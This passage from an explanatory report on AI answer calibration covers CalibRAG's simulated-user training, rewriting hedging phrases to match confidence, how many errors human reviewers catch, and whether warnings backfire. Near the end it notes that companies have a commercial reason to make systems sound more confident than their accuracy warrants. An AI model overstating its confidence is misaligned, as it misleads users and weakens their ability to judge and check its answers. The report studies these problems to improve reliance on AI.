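The operator can make this easier by showing the supporting sentence next to each claim. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred that to a bare link. An automatic faithfulness check could also remove unsupported citations before users see them.

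Showing users contradictory information may prompt more checking than showing them a confidence score. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself often asked follow-up questions. In one case, it said Tesla's first car came out in 2008 and later said 2006. A RAG system could show two documents that give different dates and let the user see which document is newer or more official.

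### CalibRAG and its simulated users

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced CalibRAG, which predicts whether a user will make the right decision after reading the system's answer. It also uses this prediction to choose the document that the answer will be based on. They created the training data as follows:

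1. GPT-4o mini turns a question from a public dataset into a search request, and the retriever returns 20 documents.
2. Llama 3.1 8B writes guidance based on one document at a time.
3. Another copy of Llama plays the user, reads the guidance and answers the original question ten times.
4. The share of correct answers becomes the document's label. If seven of the ten are right, the label is 0.7.

A lightly retrained version of Llama then learns to predict this label from the search request and the document, before the system writes any guidance. The training minimises

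loss = −[b ln f + (1 − b) ln(1 − f)]

where b is the label and f the prediction. If b is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 and predicting 0.95 gives 0.93, so the training penalises overconfidence. In use, CalibRAG scores 20 documents and answers from the one with the highest score. If that score is below 0.5, it can reword the search and try again.

On Natural Questions with keyword search, CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.060, compared with 0.192 for the best competing method. Its AUROC was 0.773 against 0.735, and the simulated users answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, against 39.4%. It also beat the other methods on three sets of medical questions, although it had no medical training data. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the prediction itself. On WebQA, another set of questions, ECE was 0.193 for the best competitor, 0.078 when CalibRAG kept the retriever's first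 document, and 0.057 when it chose among 20.

These tests used a language model in place of human users. Jang and colleagues simulated different users by changing the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is, and treated a low temperature as a cautious user. But cautious people differ from hasty ones in more than randomness. For example, they may open the source or ask someone else. A simulated user may also not share people's tendency to trust long explanations. The results therefore show that CalibRAG can predict a language model's decisions, but it still needs to be tested on people.

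### Fitting the phrase to the probability

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rewriting an answer so that its wording matches a confidence estimate. The method first estimates how confident the answer sounds, then corrects that number using answers already marked right or wrong. It then retrieves hedging phrases, rather than documents, that convey about the corrected level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% certain are right only 60% of the time, the method might replace "certainly" with "probably".

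The method stores a range of interpretations for each phrase, because people read the same words differently. In tests with five open models and three question sets, it improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models both supplied the phrases and judged how confident they sounded. Human readers may well disagree with those judgments, given the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" in *Relying on the Unreliable*. An operator should have people rate the phrases before relying on them.

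### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Sending doubtful answers to a person helps only if that person can tell which ones are wrong. In the medical test by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants had links and a search panel, but without an uncertainty display they caught only 48% of the wrong answers and rejected 17% of the right ones. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got half of them wrong.

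On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a right answer means giving a wrong one. Review therefore reduces errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

If reviewers catch 48% of the AI's wrong answers and reject 17% of its right ones, review helps only when more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong.

In the earlier worked example, 480 of the 2,000 answers to hard questions were wrong. Reviewers who performed like these participants would let about 250 wrong answers through and overturn about 260 right ones, leaving slightly more errors than before. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the reviewers would do much more damage, correcting 24 answers out of 1,000 and overturning about 160 right ones.

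Professional reviewers should do much better, because these participants had no medical jobs and the questions were deliberately hard. People may also reject fewer answers once they learn a system is usually right, but miss more of its errors. The experiments on wrong answers described here don't settle this, because the AI was wrong about half the time in most of them. A reviewer who finds one mistake in a hundred answers could easily stop looking closely, and the lawyers in *Lacey* didn't check an outline because they assumed somebody else had.

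To measure how often reviewers miss errors, an operator can add known wrong answers to the review queue and record how many each reviewer catches. This also makes errors more common, which may help keep reviewers alert. An operator can also have reviewers answer the question before they see the AI's answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw answers without hedges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that answering first, a form of "cognitive forcing", may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. It makes more sense for a benefits adviser who knows the rules than for a reviewer who knows less than the system.

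### Can warnings make things worse?

The experiment that showed the benefit of frequent warnings also provides the strongest evidence against them. First-person hedges reduced people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant called its answers "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's wish to use the system, but they did not reliably improve accuracy either. If users leave a careful system for one that sounds certain and makes more mistakes, the warnings could increase harm overall. Kim and colleagues measured only what people said they wanted, so it is unclear how many would switch.

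Overconfidence also reduces trust, as Warren and colleagues found, but only after people learn that an answer was wrong. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to sound more confident than they should, since hedging may drive users away immediately, while overconfidence does so only if users discover the mistakes.

Warnings can also make people reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but had this side effect.

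There is less evidence on whether people learn to ignore warnings. The experiments were too short to show what happens after months of use. Participants saw one answer in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, eight in the one by Kim and colleagues and 40 in the one by Steyvers and colleagues. But a warning that is usually unnecessary gives people a good reason to ignore it. In the worked example, if all 10,000 answers carried a warning, one in 20 of the answers with warnings would be wrong. Limiting warnings to the 2,000 hard questions would raise that share to about one in four and still cover 480 of the 500 errors.
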